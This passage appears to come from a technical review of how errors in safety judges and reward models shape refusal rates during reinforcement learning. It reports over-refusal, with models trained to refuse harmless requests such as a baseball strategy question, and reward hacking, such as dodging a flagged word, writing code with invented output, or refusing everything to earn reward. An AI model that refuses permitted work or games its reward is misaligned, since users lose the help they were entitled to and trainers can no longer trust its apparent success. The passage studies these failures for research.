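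A judge's errors can cause more over-refusal when they are not completely concentrated on the same requests. A flag rate of 0.8 is enough to make the model refuse nearly every time, so a false positive rate of 10% can affect an eighth of harmless requests rather than a tenth. With a very small β, a flag rate just above 0.5 is enough, and the same false positive rate could lead to nearly 20% over-refusal.

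Real errors are probably closer to the concentrated end. A judge that reacts to the word "kill" will flag most questions about stopping a process, and Hu's results on alarming wording fit this pattern. Over-refusal also depends on how well the model distinguishes requests. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, and the model learns each request separately, every flag rate is either 0 or 1, and over-refusal on the training requests roughly equals the false positive rate. If the model treats many requests alike, correct verdicts on some can cancel mistakes on others.

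To use the formula, a developer therefore needs the flag rate, q, for each group of similar requests. Testing many paraphrases of a request gives a first estimate, since a model will often treat paraphrases alike. The estimate has to be fairly precise when q is near 0.5. If the judge flags 50 of 100 independently chosen wordings, the 95% interval for q runs from about 0.4 to 0.6, and at β = 0.1 the predicted refusal rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 28%. Groups that the judge flags 5% or 95% of the time need far fewer tests.

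### When the judge misses harmful requests

The same arithmetic works for false negatives. Let m be the share of a group of harmful requests that the judge misses. The average reward is then m for answering and 1 − m for refusing, so training shifts the log-odds of answering by (2m − 1)/β. If a model answers 5% of these requests before training, it will answer 0.002% of them after training when the judge misses 10%, 0.7% when the judge misses 40%, 28% when it misses 60%, and 95% when it misses 80%.

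Many models answer far more than 5% of harmful requests before safety training. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a large language model judged only 47.5% of the starting model's non-reasoning responses safe on a test set of mostly harmful prompts. If a model starts out answering half of harmful requests and the judge's misses are spread evenly across them, a 40% miss rate leaves 12% under-refusal and a 10% miss rate leaves 0.03%. If the judge always misses the same 10% of requests, under-refusal is about 10%.

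Spreading a judge's errors evenly across requests is an advantage only if the judge is wrong less than half the time. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items in Hu's tests. If a judge missed 54% of the harmful requests in every group, the model that starts out answering half of them would end up answering 69% at β = 0.1. If the judge always missed the same 54% of harmful requests and caught the rest, the model would end up answering 54%.

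Karne found that monitors miss more of the harmful requests that a model answers, which suggests that misses will often be concentrated among the requests where training most needs to correct the model. If the judge misses half of such a group at random, q is 0.5 and the reward does not change how often the model answers.

### When the judge scores the response

With a judge that scores responses, refusals can win long before the judge is wrong half the time. A refusal is always safe, so suppose that the judge never flags one. Let the reward be a helpfulness score minus a penalty of 5 for any response that the judge flags. A good answer to the Python question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and a polite refusal scores 0.3. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of the safe answers, the average rewards are:

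answering: 0.9 − 5f

refusing: 0.3

Refusing wins when 5f is greater than 0.6, which means when the judge flags more than 12% of safe answers. In general:

threshold = (helpfulness of an answer − helpfulness of a refusal) ÷ penalty

The log-odds of refusal now shift by (5f − 0.6)/β. At β = 0.1, a model that initially refuses 5% of the time ends up refusing 1.9% of the time when f is 10%, 19% when f is 15%, and 74% when f is 20%. Doubling the penalty to 10 lowers the threshold above which refusals increase from f = 12% to f = 6%.

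The same penalty makes the reward very tolerant of false negatives. If a harmful answer also scores 0.9 for helpfulness, answering a harmful request wins only when the judge misses more than 88% of such answers. A developer who raises the penalty to protect against missed harm gets that protection by accepting fewer false positives before refusal wins. (A reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, like that of Yuan and colleagues, has a different threshold.)

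The 12% threshold assumes that the model can't predict which answers the judge will flag. Suppose instead that the judge always flags the 20% of answers that use the word "kill" and no others. The model can then get the full reward by writing "terminate". The optimum weights each response by e^(reward/β), so the unflagged answers dominate, and the refusal rate falls to about 0.02% instead of rising to 74%. Shapira and colleagues note more generally that the average of these exponential weights determines the direction of the change, and that the average reward reliably predicts it only when the reward pressure is weak. Before using the 12% threshold, a developer therefore has to check whether the judge's false positives follow a pattern that the model could learn to avoid.

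Published rewards have very different thresholds. The Qwen team's first reward scored only safety. Refusals always earn 1 and answers earn an average of 1 − f, where f is the fraction that the judge flags, so the threshold is zero and refusing scores higher even if the judge flags only one answer in a hundred. In the team's second reward, a separate model scores helpfulness, but a refusal can score at most −5 and a response that the judge calls unsafe at most −10. If an unflagged answer scores 0, refusing scores higher on average only when the judge flags more than half of the answers. If it scores 5, the threshold is 67%. The refusal rates after training differed in the direction expected from these thresholds. In the model's reasoning mode, the first reward raised the refusal rate on the mostly harmful test set from 6.5% to 95.2%, and the second left it at 6.2%.

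A bonus for answering can remove the threshold. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a reward that gives 0.5 for a safe response to a "sensitive" prompt and another 1.0 for complying. If the two parts are added together, a safe answer earns 1.5, a flagged answer 1.0 and a refusal 0.5, so no false positive rate makes refusing the better choice, but an answer that really is unsafe also earns more than a refusal. Prompts labelled harmful get no bonus for compliance, so a harmless request with that label has a threshold of zero.

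A model can over-refuse even when the judge produces no false positives, if the helpfulness score fails to favour answers over refusals. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) first trained a model at OpenAI with a reward model that had learned from human ratings. The trained model had a perfect safety score but refused every request in their test set that it should have answered. They traced the problem to the comparison data, which contained too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests. The reward model had therefore not learned to score answers to such requests above refusals, which makes the threshold in the formula zero or below.

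### Probabilities and preference scores as rewards

Some judges give a probability of harm instead of a verdict. If the reward is that probability for refusing and 1 minus that probability for answering, the average probability replaces q in the formula. Suppose β = 0.1 and a judge gives every request in a harmless group a probability of 0.55. Converting these scores to verdicts makes q equal to 1 and raises the refusal rate from 5% to 99.9%. Using the probabilities directly raises the log-odds of refusal by only 1, which brings the refusal rate to 12.5%.

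Calibration therefore affects refusals even when it changes no verdict. Temperature scaling at the strength that suited Llama-3.1-8B lowers a score of 99% to about 62%. For a group of harmless requests scored at 99%, this would reduce the predicted refusal rate from 99.9% to 37%. It would also weaken the push towards refusing harmful requests, so the developer would have to check the refusal rates for both kinds of request.

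Preference models exaggerate a majority more than 0-or-1 verdicts do. If a Bradley-Terry model gives a refusal a probability w of being preferred to an answer, their scores differ by ln(w/(1 − w)), and dividing this by β gives the shift in the log-odds of refusal. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of refusal by (w/(1 − w))^10. Slocum and colleagues calculate that an 80% preference for one of two equally likely responses makes the policy produce it 99.9999% of the time. With a 60% preference for refusals, a model that starts out refusing 5% of the time ends up refusing 75% of the time, compared with 28% when a judge flags 60% of the requests.

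### Where real training departs from the calculation

The formula treats each group of requests separately, but training on one group changes a model's behaviour on others. The Qwen team trained only on harmful prompts, so the formula predicts no change for harmless ones. Yet the model trained with the first reward apparently refused most of the harmless test prompts too.

Training may also stop well short of the optimum. A model with a starting refusal rate of 0.01% would reach 69% if the judge flagged every request in the group and β were 0.1. But with eight responses per request, only about one request in 1,250 would get a refusal at the start, so the refusal rate might never start to rise in a run of ordinary length. The result also depends on the training algorithm, which the formula leaves out. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026)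 trained models that read both images and text with a deliberately bad reward, which gave +5 to one exact refusal sentence and −1 to everything else. An evaluator model classed 48–53% of responses as reward hacking after training with GRPO, and 67–68% after training with another algorithm, RLOO. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's normalisation, which dilutes extreme rewards.

For 0-or-1 rewards, the normalisation in GRPO has the opposite effect on the predicted end point. The standard deviation of these rewards is at most about 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the gap between refusing and answering, as if β were half as large or smaller. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a separate formula for this case and proves that, under mild assumptions, the chance of earning the reward settles above its starting value. If most verdicts on a group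 of harmless requests are false positives, the model therefore ends up refusing those requests more often. Kim and Kumar also add a bonus for varied output, which the simple formula leaves out.

Some developers drop the KL penalty, which pulls the policy toward its starting refusal rate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a study of programming tasks, reports that without the penalty the end point depends only on the sign of Youden's index (J). For a group of harmless requests, J is 1 − 2q, where q is the flag rate, so the dividing line is again a flag rate of one half.

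The formula also assumes that the policy can take on any set of probabilities. At the optimum, the probabilities of all answers change by one factor and those of all refusals by another, so the model would keep its variety of wording. Dymetman tested this on a toy model that produced sequences of three symbols. A checker accepted 9 of the 27 possible sequences, but the model chose each symbol based only on the previous one, so it couldn't reproduce the ideal distribution. As β shrank, the share of accepted sequences rose towards 100%, as the formula predicts, but the model concentrated its probability on fewer sequences, with 97% on three of them at β = 0.2 and 97% on one at β = 0.1. By analogy, a language model could end up with roughly the predicted refusal rate while repeating a single stock refusal.

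Finally, the calculation assumes the flag rate is fixed. This is reasonable for a judge that reads only requests, because the requests don't change during training. But a judge that reads responses sees whatever the policy writes, so its error rate can rise or fall as the policy changes. A developer who measured f on the starting model's answers would need to measure it again on later ones and repeat the calculation.

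## Random errors, consistent errors and errors a model can exploit

During training, a model can learn to avoid some of its judge's errors and trigger others, so training with two judges that have the same error rate can produce very different models. In the mathematics and programming studies that tested this, a checker decides whether an answer is correct. Its errors are random if they depend only on whether the answer is correct, and consistent if they depend on some other feature, such as a word or a format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, calls a consistent error exploitable if it rewards wrong answers and the model can produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

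### Random errors change the speed of learning, and sometimes its direction

GRPO, which scores each response against its group's average, also divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. Rad and colleagues calculated what random errors do to this kind of training. The key quantity is Youden's index:

J = share of correct answers that earn reward − share of wrong answers that earn reward

After the division, correct answers have an average advantage over wrong ones of J/σ. If p is the model's probability of giving a wrong answer and η is the learning rate, then:

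change in p per step = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because a group needs both right and wrong answers to provide a contrast, and once because a probability close to 0 or 1 is hard to move. When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed. When J is zero, training pushes p in neither direction, and when J is negative, wrong answers become more common until they dominate.

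To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems, with no KL penalty. They flipped test results at random to produce each value of J. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows its average score after two passes through the training data.

| J | Wrong answers rewarded | Correct answers denied reward | Problems solved |
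|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changed where the equation predicts. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends. But the scores were still well apart when the runs stopped, so the claim about the end point rests on the theory. The claim also applies only without a KL penalty, because with one the end point also depends on J, much as it does in the log-odds formula.

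The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because of σ. At the start, most answers are wrong, so a checker that denies reward to 70% of correct answers gives almost every answer 0, and σ is about 0.19. With a checker that rewards 70% of wrong answers, σ is about 0.44. By the equation, learning starts 2.3 times faster with the checker that denies reward to correct answers.

The effect on refusals depends on J for each group of similar requests. A harm judge that flags 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has an overall J of 0.8. But if it flags 60% of questions about stopping a process, J for that group is 1 − 2q = −0.2, with q = 0.6.

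The equation also suggests that mistaken refusals spread slowly at first. If the judge flags every request in a group, refusals increase about 12 times faster when the model refuses half the time than when it refuses 5% of the time.

### Consistent errors can delay, stall or ruin training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested consistent errors by training two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. A program supplied the right answers, so the researchers could add whatever errors they chose to the reward and still track the models' true accuracy. They trained the models for 500 steps with a close variant of GRPO, using four responses per question.

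| Error in the reward | Qwen, correct on first attempt | OLMo, correct on first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of wrong answers rewarded at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Half of right answers denied reward at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Right answers denied reward if they contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Answers within 10% of the right value rewarded | 69.2% | 54.3% |
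| Any answer containing "Certainly" rewarded | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "python" rewarded | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when half of its right answers went unrewarded. Consistently denying reward for one format did little lasting damage, because the models dropped that format and kept learning. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so almost no correct answer earned reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

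Wrongly rewarded answers did far more damage. When near misses earned reward, almost every response was earning it by about step 50, so rewards hardly differed within groups and accuracy stopped improving. When the word "Certainly" earned reward, the models opened with it and mostly kept their correct working. Rewarding "python" led them to write code and make up its output, and their arithmetic collapsed. OLMo3-32B, a larger model, showed the same pattern.

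Two measurements of the starting model largely predicted whether a wrongly rewarded phrase would do this kind of damage. One is the phrase's initial frequency. The other is its conditional advantage, which compares responses containing the phrase with the rest of their group:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the responses that contain the phrase

The "true" advantage is the one that an error-free checker would give. A positive value means that responses with the phrase tend to be better than the others, and a negative value means that they tend to be worse. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

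| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers led to collapse, and the model began repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem. A rarer phrase with almost the same conditional advantage faded away. Phrases associated with right answers became more common and led to a plateau.

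The models did not exploit the undeserved reward for writing "python" when they received it only half the time. An instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the word learned normally.

The average error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues rewarded only near misses above the right value, or only those below it, which halved the accepted range. This lowered the initial error rate, but the trained models did worse, apparently because the reward now pushed their answers in one direction.

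### Why one study calls errors tolerable and another destructive

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 Python problems. They picked a share of the response groups at random and inverted every test result in them, so that passing programs failed and failing ones passed. Without errors, the average score was 0.890. Inverting 20% of groups lowered it by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. At 40% and above, the score dropped substantially. The estimates are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

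Training tolerates some inverted groups because the correct groups outweigh them. Inverting a group reverses the advantage of every response in it, so if 20% of groups are inverted, they cancel an equal share of the other 80% and leave 60% of the original push. Errors on single responses lowered the score more. The best score averaged 0.891 with 10% of groups inverted and 0.864 with 10% of individual responses inverted, although the second figure comes from only two runs.

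Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a very different conclusion. They took a mathematics dataset whose reference answers were all supposed to be wrong, removed the 16.4% they found unsuitable, mostly because the answers were right, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. On three groups of benchmarks, it was 8.5 to 10 points less accurate than the same model trained on correct answers. Human mistakes also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for writing database queries, and models trained on the corrected version were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than those trained on the original.

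Gupta and Joshi argue that the two studies reached different results mainly because they tested different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so over several passes the correct results could outweigh the inverted ones. In Zhu and Kang's study, each question kept the same wrong answer, and these answers came from the model's own earlier attempts, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was 149% higher than on correct data, and training strengthened mistakes it already tended to make.

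Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled errors do not represent a judge with persistent blind spots. They also did one run with each of two language models as the judge. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. In the run with the smaller judge, the judge's reward kept rising while the true score fell.

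Even random errors can do serious damage, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B lost about four points when 40% of questions had inverted rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so any tolerance for errors found in these studies may not extend to other model families.

Persistent errors can also be fairly harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a widely used set of programming problems whose tests, about three per problem, accept the same wrong programs every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems with the original tests, and again with about 105 other tests per problem, repeating each set-up five times. The weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but the two sets of models differed by only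 0.20 points on new problems.

The weak tests gave correct and incorrect programs the same reward, so in most groups they did not favour the incorrect ones. Incorrect programs made up about 15% of the rewarded programs both early and late in training, and the starting model already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang's runs lasted 400 steps, and the results might differ with longer runs or larger models.

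### A low average error does not guarantee a good policy

Measuring the judge more carefully before training doesn't completely solve the problem. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises a proof that a reward model can have a low average error and still lead to a bad policy, even with a KL penalty. If a type of response is very rare in the test set, its score can be badly wrong with almost no effect on the average error, and training may then make that type common. Lukas gives the example of a reward model that correctly prefers refusals to dangerous questions, except when the harmful answer is written in an unusual style.

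The optimum from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a style of response starts with a probability of one in a million and the reward model scores it one point higher than all other responses. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy uses that style 99.8% of the time.

This is a worst case. The proof shows that such a reward model is possible but not that it is likely, and Lukas expects deep learning to do better in many settings. Real training may also never sample a one-in-a-million response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that if only improbable responses have wrong scores, training on those scores stays close to training on correct ones. The guarantee weakens quickly in longer runs, because the maximum starting probability it allows for those responses shrinks exponentially with training time.

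For a harm judge, these results apply mostly to under-refusal, because harmful answers in an unusual style are rare at the start of training. They are less reassuring about over-refusal, because refusals are often already common.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a trainer can observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect wrongly rewarded answers. Reward can rise while correctness falls. A developer therefore needs some trusted labels from outside the training loop, which for refusals means having people check both the requests and the model's responses.

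### Why a mistaken refusal resembles an exploit

None of these experiments trained a model to refuse, so applying their results to refusals is an inference. The closest match is a request judge that always flags a harmless question. In the worked example, the model initially refuses the Python question 25% of the time. Refusal has a conditional advantage of −1.73, which is its correct score of −0.75 divided by the standard deviation of 0.43. In the arithmetic experiments, "reason step by" had a frequency of 12.8% and a conditional advantage of −0.13, and it led to collapse.

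The refusal case is also worse because a false positive on a request takes reward away from good answers. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded a phrase, right answers without it still earned reward. In the refusal case, "collapse" would mean that the model refuses the request every time.

Refusal is also easier for a model to find than most exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A model that has been through safety fine-tuning can already refuse, so it doesn't have to discover the behavior. The same short refusal fits any request, and a response judge will normally label it safe.

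When good answers lose their reward in safety training, a model can still earn reward by refusing. In arithmetic, a model whose correct answers all went unrewarded would get 0 for everything and learn nothing. If a safety judge flags a single word, the model can get round it by rewording its answer, much as Qwen got round the ban on English. If the judge flags every useful answer on a topic, refusing may be the only way to earn the reward.

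When a request judge wrongly flags a harmless request, it inverts the rewards for the whole group of responses, as in the experiments of Plesner and colleagues. But if the judge gives the same verdict on every pass, its errors are closer to the fixed wrong answers of Zhu and Kang. If the model wrongly flags the same requests as the judge, training could likewise strengthen the model's existing caution.

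Giving refusals partial credit may keep them common even without false positives. Shang and colleagues prove that a response with a middling reward can gain probability and delay learning for a long time if it starts out more common than the best response. A polite refusal that scores 0.3 for helpfulness, against 0.9 for a good answer, could have this effect in a model that refuses most of the time. Their result suggests giving such refusals a lower score than they deserve.

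The comparison is limited because a phrase in the arithmetic experiments earned reward on every question, while refusing a harmless request earns reward only when the request judge makes a mistake. If the model can tell which questions the judge wrongly flags, it could learn to refuse everything on one topic, and its overall refusal rate might barely change. If it can't, the judge's correct verdicts discourage refusing, much as the model lost its preference for "python" when the word earned an undeserved reward only half the time.

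Zhang's result is another reason for caution, because it shows that persistent errors don't always grow. A response judge that passes both refusals and good answers is like the weak programming tests, since it doesn't reward one over the other. For refusals to become more common, something else has to favour them, such as false positives on good answers or the effect of training on harmful requests.

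The starting model matters too. Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding near misses led to a plateau in their two main models, but to collapse in an instruction-tuned Qwen model at most of the error margins they tried. Models that go through safety training have usually been instruction-tuned too, so these experiments may not predict the outcome of safety training even if the errors closely match.

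## What happened when imperfect judges trained refusals

In the mathematics and programming experiments, researchers could count every error in the reward because a program supplied the right answers. No program supplies right answers for refusals, so researchers know less about their judge's errors. They also usually change several things at once. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, where Mu and colleagues trained models in 2024 with graders of four sizes, human ratings, and about ten variations on these two approaches. Their models are old, but later studies report less about the judge.

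### A reward built from short statements

OpenAI's written policy sorted requests into three types. Some, such as requests for help with a crime, called for a hard refusal, ideally a brief apology and a statement that the model couldn't help. Others, such as messages from someone talking of suicide, called for a soft refusal, ideally a sympathetic apology that encouraged the person to seek help. The model was supposed to answer everything else, including borderline requests that were harmless.

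A language model, the grader, read each response and gave the probability that each of 13 to 18 short statements was true, such as that the response contains an apology or judges the user. The reward added these probabilities, and a few combinations of them, to the score of an ordinary reward model that had learned only about helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × P(statement 1) + w₂ × P(statement 2) + …

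To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses of known quality to each training prompt, from ideal to unacceptable. They then minimised this loss over all pairs:

loss = max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better one)

A pair of responses stops contributing to the fit once the better one leads by at least one point. About 300 prompts per type were enough to fit the weights. People labelled only 518 responses, which were used to tune the grader's instructions. OpenAI has used rewards of this kind since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

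### Larger graders, fewer needless refusals

The next table shows how the reward changed as the grader got larger. Ranking error is the share of comparisons in which a flawed response scored higher than an ideal one.

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Accuracy on single statements | Ranking error, requests to answer | Ranking error, soft refusals | Ranking error, hard refusals |
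|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.001% | 43.8% | 32.7% | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 17.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Largest | 100% | 93.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Mu and colleagues used each grader to train a medium-sized model. Models trained with larger graders over-refused less and were about equally safe. The grader errors in the table may explain this. Even the smallest grader nearly always ranked the ideal hard refusal first, so every model got a fairly reliable training signal to refuse dangerous requests. The same grader made six times as many mistakes on requests the model should answer, so the signal to answer was much weaker.

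The style of the refusals, by contrast, was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle ones and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues think that small graders mainly encourage refusal, so the model learns to refuse well, and that with mid-sized graders it learns to refuse less often but doesn't learn good style.

Accuracy on single statements would have been a poor guide to these results. When judging whether a response says it can't comply, the smallest grader was right 5.6% of the time and the next smallest 94.4%. These figures add up to 100%, and the two graders' accuracies do so to within two points on 13 of the 21 statements. One grader probably gave nearly the same answer every time and the other gave the opposite. An accuracy of 94% reached that way doesn't measure the grader's ability to recognise a refusal. But the reward used probabilities, and a grader that always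 answers "no" may still give "yes" a probability of 20% for real refusals and 5% for everything else. The fitted weights can use that difference, which would explain how such a weak grader ranked about 95% of the comparisons for hard refusals correctly. A developer choosing between graders should therefore measure the ranking error of the finished reward.

The experiment doesn't show how much over-refusal a given number of false positives causes, because a larger grader makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Also, some of the ranking errors on requests the model should answer involve flaws other than refusing, such as a judgmental tone.

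### The run that refused everything

Training on the human ratings went wrong in a different way. It produced the model, mentioned earlier, that refused every harmless request in the test set, although nobody had labelled those requests harmful.

Annotators collected four responses to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The instructions asked for varied responses but didn't say how often the set for a harmless prompt should include a refusal, and only a third of those sets had a badly rated refusal. Across the data, refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as bad ones. Although the safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, this imbalance led the model to score refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers.

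With scores that close, the small advantages of refusing can decide the outcome. Refusing also scores well on dangerous requests, so a model that can't tell them from harmless ones does best by refusing both. A stock apology is also easier to get right than a good answer. Mu and colleagues describe the reward as easier to hack, meaning the model can earn a high reward without doing what its trainers wanted.

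The researchers fixed the problem by replacing one of the less-than-ideal responses to every harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then retraining the reward model. This took little work, but they had found the problem only after a full training run. Using the reward model to score a few hundred refusals and answers to harmless prompts before that run would have exposed it.

### Human ratings and rules compared

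Mu and colleagues used the corrected model, which no longer refused everything, as the baseline for their rules. Members of the team judged responses from the largest models without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Harmless requests not refused | Responses free of unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Human safety ratings, corrected | 84.7% | 100% |
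| Rules | 97.0% | 97.3% |

The model trained on human ratings still refused about one harmless request in seven, including one for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The model trained with rules answered that success depends on several factors, including the runner's skills.

Training with rules made the model less safe than training with human ratings, and the last column makes the difference look smaller than it is. The evaluation included 283 requests the model should answer and only 70 it should refuse, and the column seems to cover all of them. An unsafe share of 2.7% would then be nine or ten responses. If they all came from the 70 dangerous requests, about one in seven of those got unsafe content. An automatic check of responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, found unsafe content in 4.0% of responses from the model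 trained with rules, 0.2% from the one trained with human ratings, and 31% from the one trained only for helpfulness.

The harmless requests came from two places. XSTest supplied 198. The other 85 or so apparently came from WildChat, where OpenAI's moderation model had flagged them as unsafe, but the evaluators judged that the model should answer them, making them false positives of a harm classifier. The model with human ratings refused only 4.5% of the XSTest prompts, or about nine. To reach its overall rate of 15.3%, it must have refused about 34 of the other 85, or 40%. The same arithmetic gives a refusal rate of roughly 9% on those 85 for the model with rules. These are estimates, since an automatic grader produced the XSTest figure, but they suggest that most of the over-refusal was on requests that a classifier had also wrongly flagged.

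The comparison also happened to test the effect of wrong labels. An automatic classifier labeled which of 5,871 training prompts the model should answer in the run with rules, while people decided this in the run with human ratings. The classifier marked 2,855 prompts for an answer, and people agreed on 2,427 of them (85%). People had marked 2,679 for an answer, so if their labels were right, the classifier wrongly marked about 250 harmless prompts for refusal, a false positive rate of 9%. It also missed 13% of the prompts that people thought the model should refuse. The model trained with rules had worse request labels but still over-refused far less, so in this study the ranking of refusals against answers mattered more than the labels on requests.

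### What each part contributed

Mu and colleagues also tested medium-sized models with parts of the method removed or changed. The headings for over-refusal and safety appear to be swapped in their table of results. As printed, the model with human ratings would be the least safe and refuse almost nothing, which contradicts the text and the main results. The figures below assume this swap and give failures instead of successes.

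| Training of the medium-sized model | Over-refusal | Responses with unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 4.4% | 15.1% |
| Human ratings | 24.7% | 0.7% |
| Human ratings, cut to 518 responses | 28.5% | 5.1% |
| Rules | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Rules added to the reward model with human ratings | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Rules, without fine-tuning on ideal responses | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Rules, without the helpfulness score on safety prompts | 8.7% | 5.9% |
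| Fine-tuning on ideal responses, no rules afterwards | 4.4% | 10.8% |
| Rules with weights set by hand | 9.7% | 3.8% |
| The same weights multiplied by ten | 12.3% | 1.4% |

(For another pair of runs, with outdated safety data, the text fits the printed headings instead. The table leaves them out, because the two readings disagree about whether the rules mainly reduced over-refusal or unsafe content.)

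Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human ratings cut over-refusal from 24.7% to 8.3%. This requires no new ratings, which makes it useful for anyone with a cautious reward model. The result for 518 responses suggests that a small set of human ratings is a poor way to teach a model when to answer and when to refuse.

Training with a higher ratio of prompts that call for refusal to prompts that call for an answer made the model safer but also more likely to over-refuse. A larger overall share of safety prompts also improved safety and slightly increased over-refusal. Increasing only the number of soft-refusal prompts, from about one for every four prompts that call for an answer to about one for each, improved the style of soft refusals without hurting the other measures.

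### When refusing earns full marks

The rules penalised needless refusals directly, but the safety-only reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* did not. For training, the Qwen team kept only the harmful prompts to which the starting model, Qwen3-4B, gave both safe and unsafe responses. This left about 6,700 prompts for its non-reasoning mode and 13,700 for its reasoning mode. The table shows refusal rates alongside measures of safety and general quality. "Combined" is the team's second reward, which also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals.

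| Mode and reward | Responses that refuse | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Win rate on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, before training | 12.9% | 47.5% | 64.7% | 9.5% |
| Safety only | 96.6% | 99.7% | 100% | 8.5% |
| Combined | 5.3% | 86.5% | 98.1% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning, before training | 6.5% | 43.8% | 59.0% | 13.7% |
| Safety only | 95.2% | 99.7% | 100% | 11.7% |
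| Combined | 6.2% | 83.4% | 97.4% | 16.6% |

With the safety-only reward, the model learned to refuse almost every request in both modes. This is reward hacking even without errors by the judge, because the trainers wanted something the reward didn't measure. Tests of ability would have shown almost no sign of it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the non-reasoning model scored 19.1% before training and 19.5% after.

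With the combined reward, the model refused about 5% of prompts in a test set where 90% were harmful. WildGuard still judged 98.1% of its responses safe, but Qwen3-235B judged only 86.5% safe. The two evaluators disagreed about far more responses than they did when the model refused everything. Measured safety depends much more on the judge when a model gives partial or redirected help than when it simply refuses.

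A smaller example shows that refusals can spread to harmless requests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, trained a helper model that writes a safety note in front of each request before a larger model reads it. When they trained the helper only on adversarial prompts, it wrote a note describing a school mathematics question about children chasing an ice cream truck as an attempt to get round safety filters. Llama-3.1-70B, which had solved the question without the note, then refused to answer it. The paper gives only this example and doesn't report how often such refusals happened. To fix the problem, the researchers added mathematics questions to the training and rewarded correct answers to them.

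### Runs that changed the judge or its labels

Two studies from late 2026 come closer to varying the judge while keeping the rest of the training fixed. Lee and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model for 300 steps with several rewards on harmful prompts, doing two runs per reward. The main reward came from Jev, their commercial classifier. The table shows how often the models refused prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

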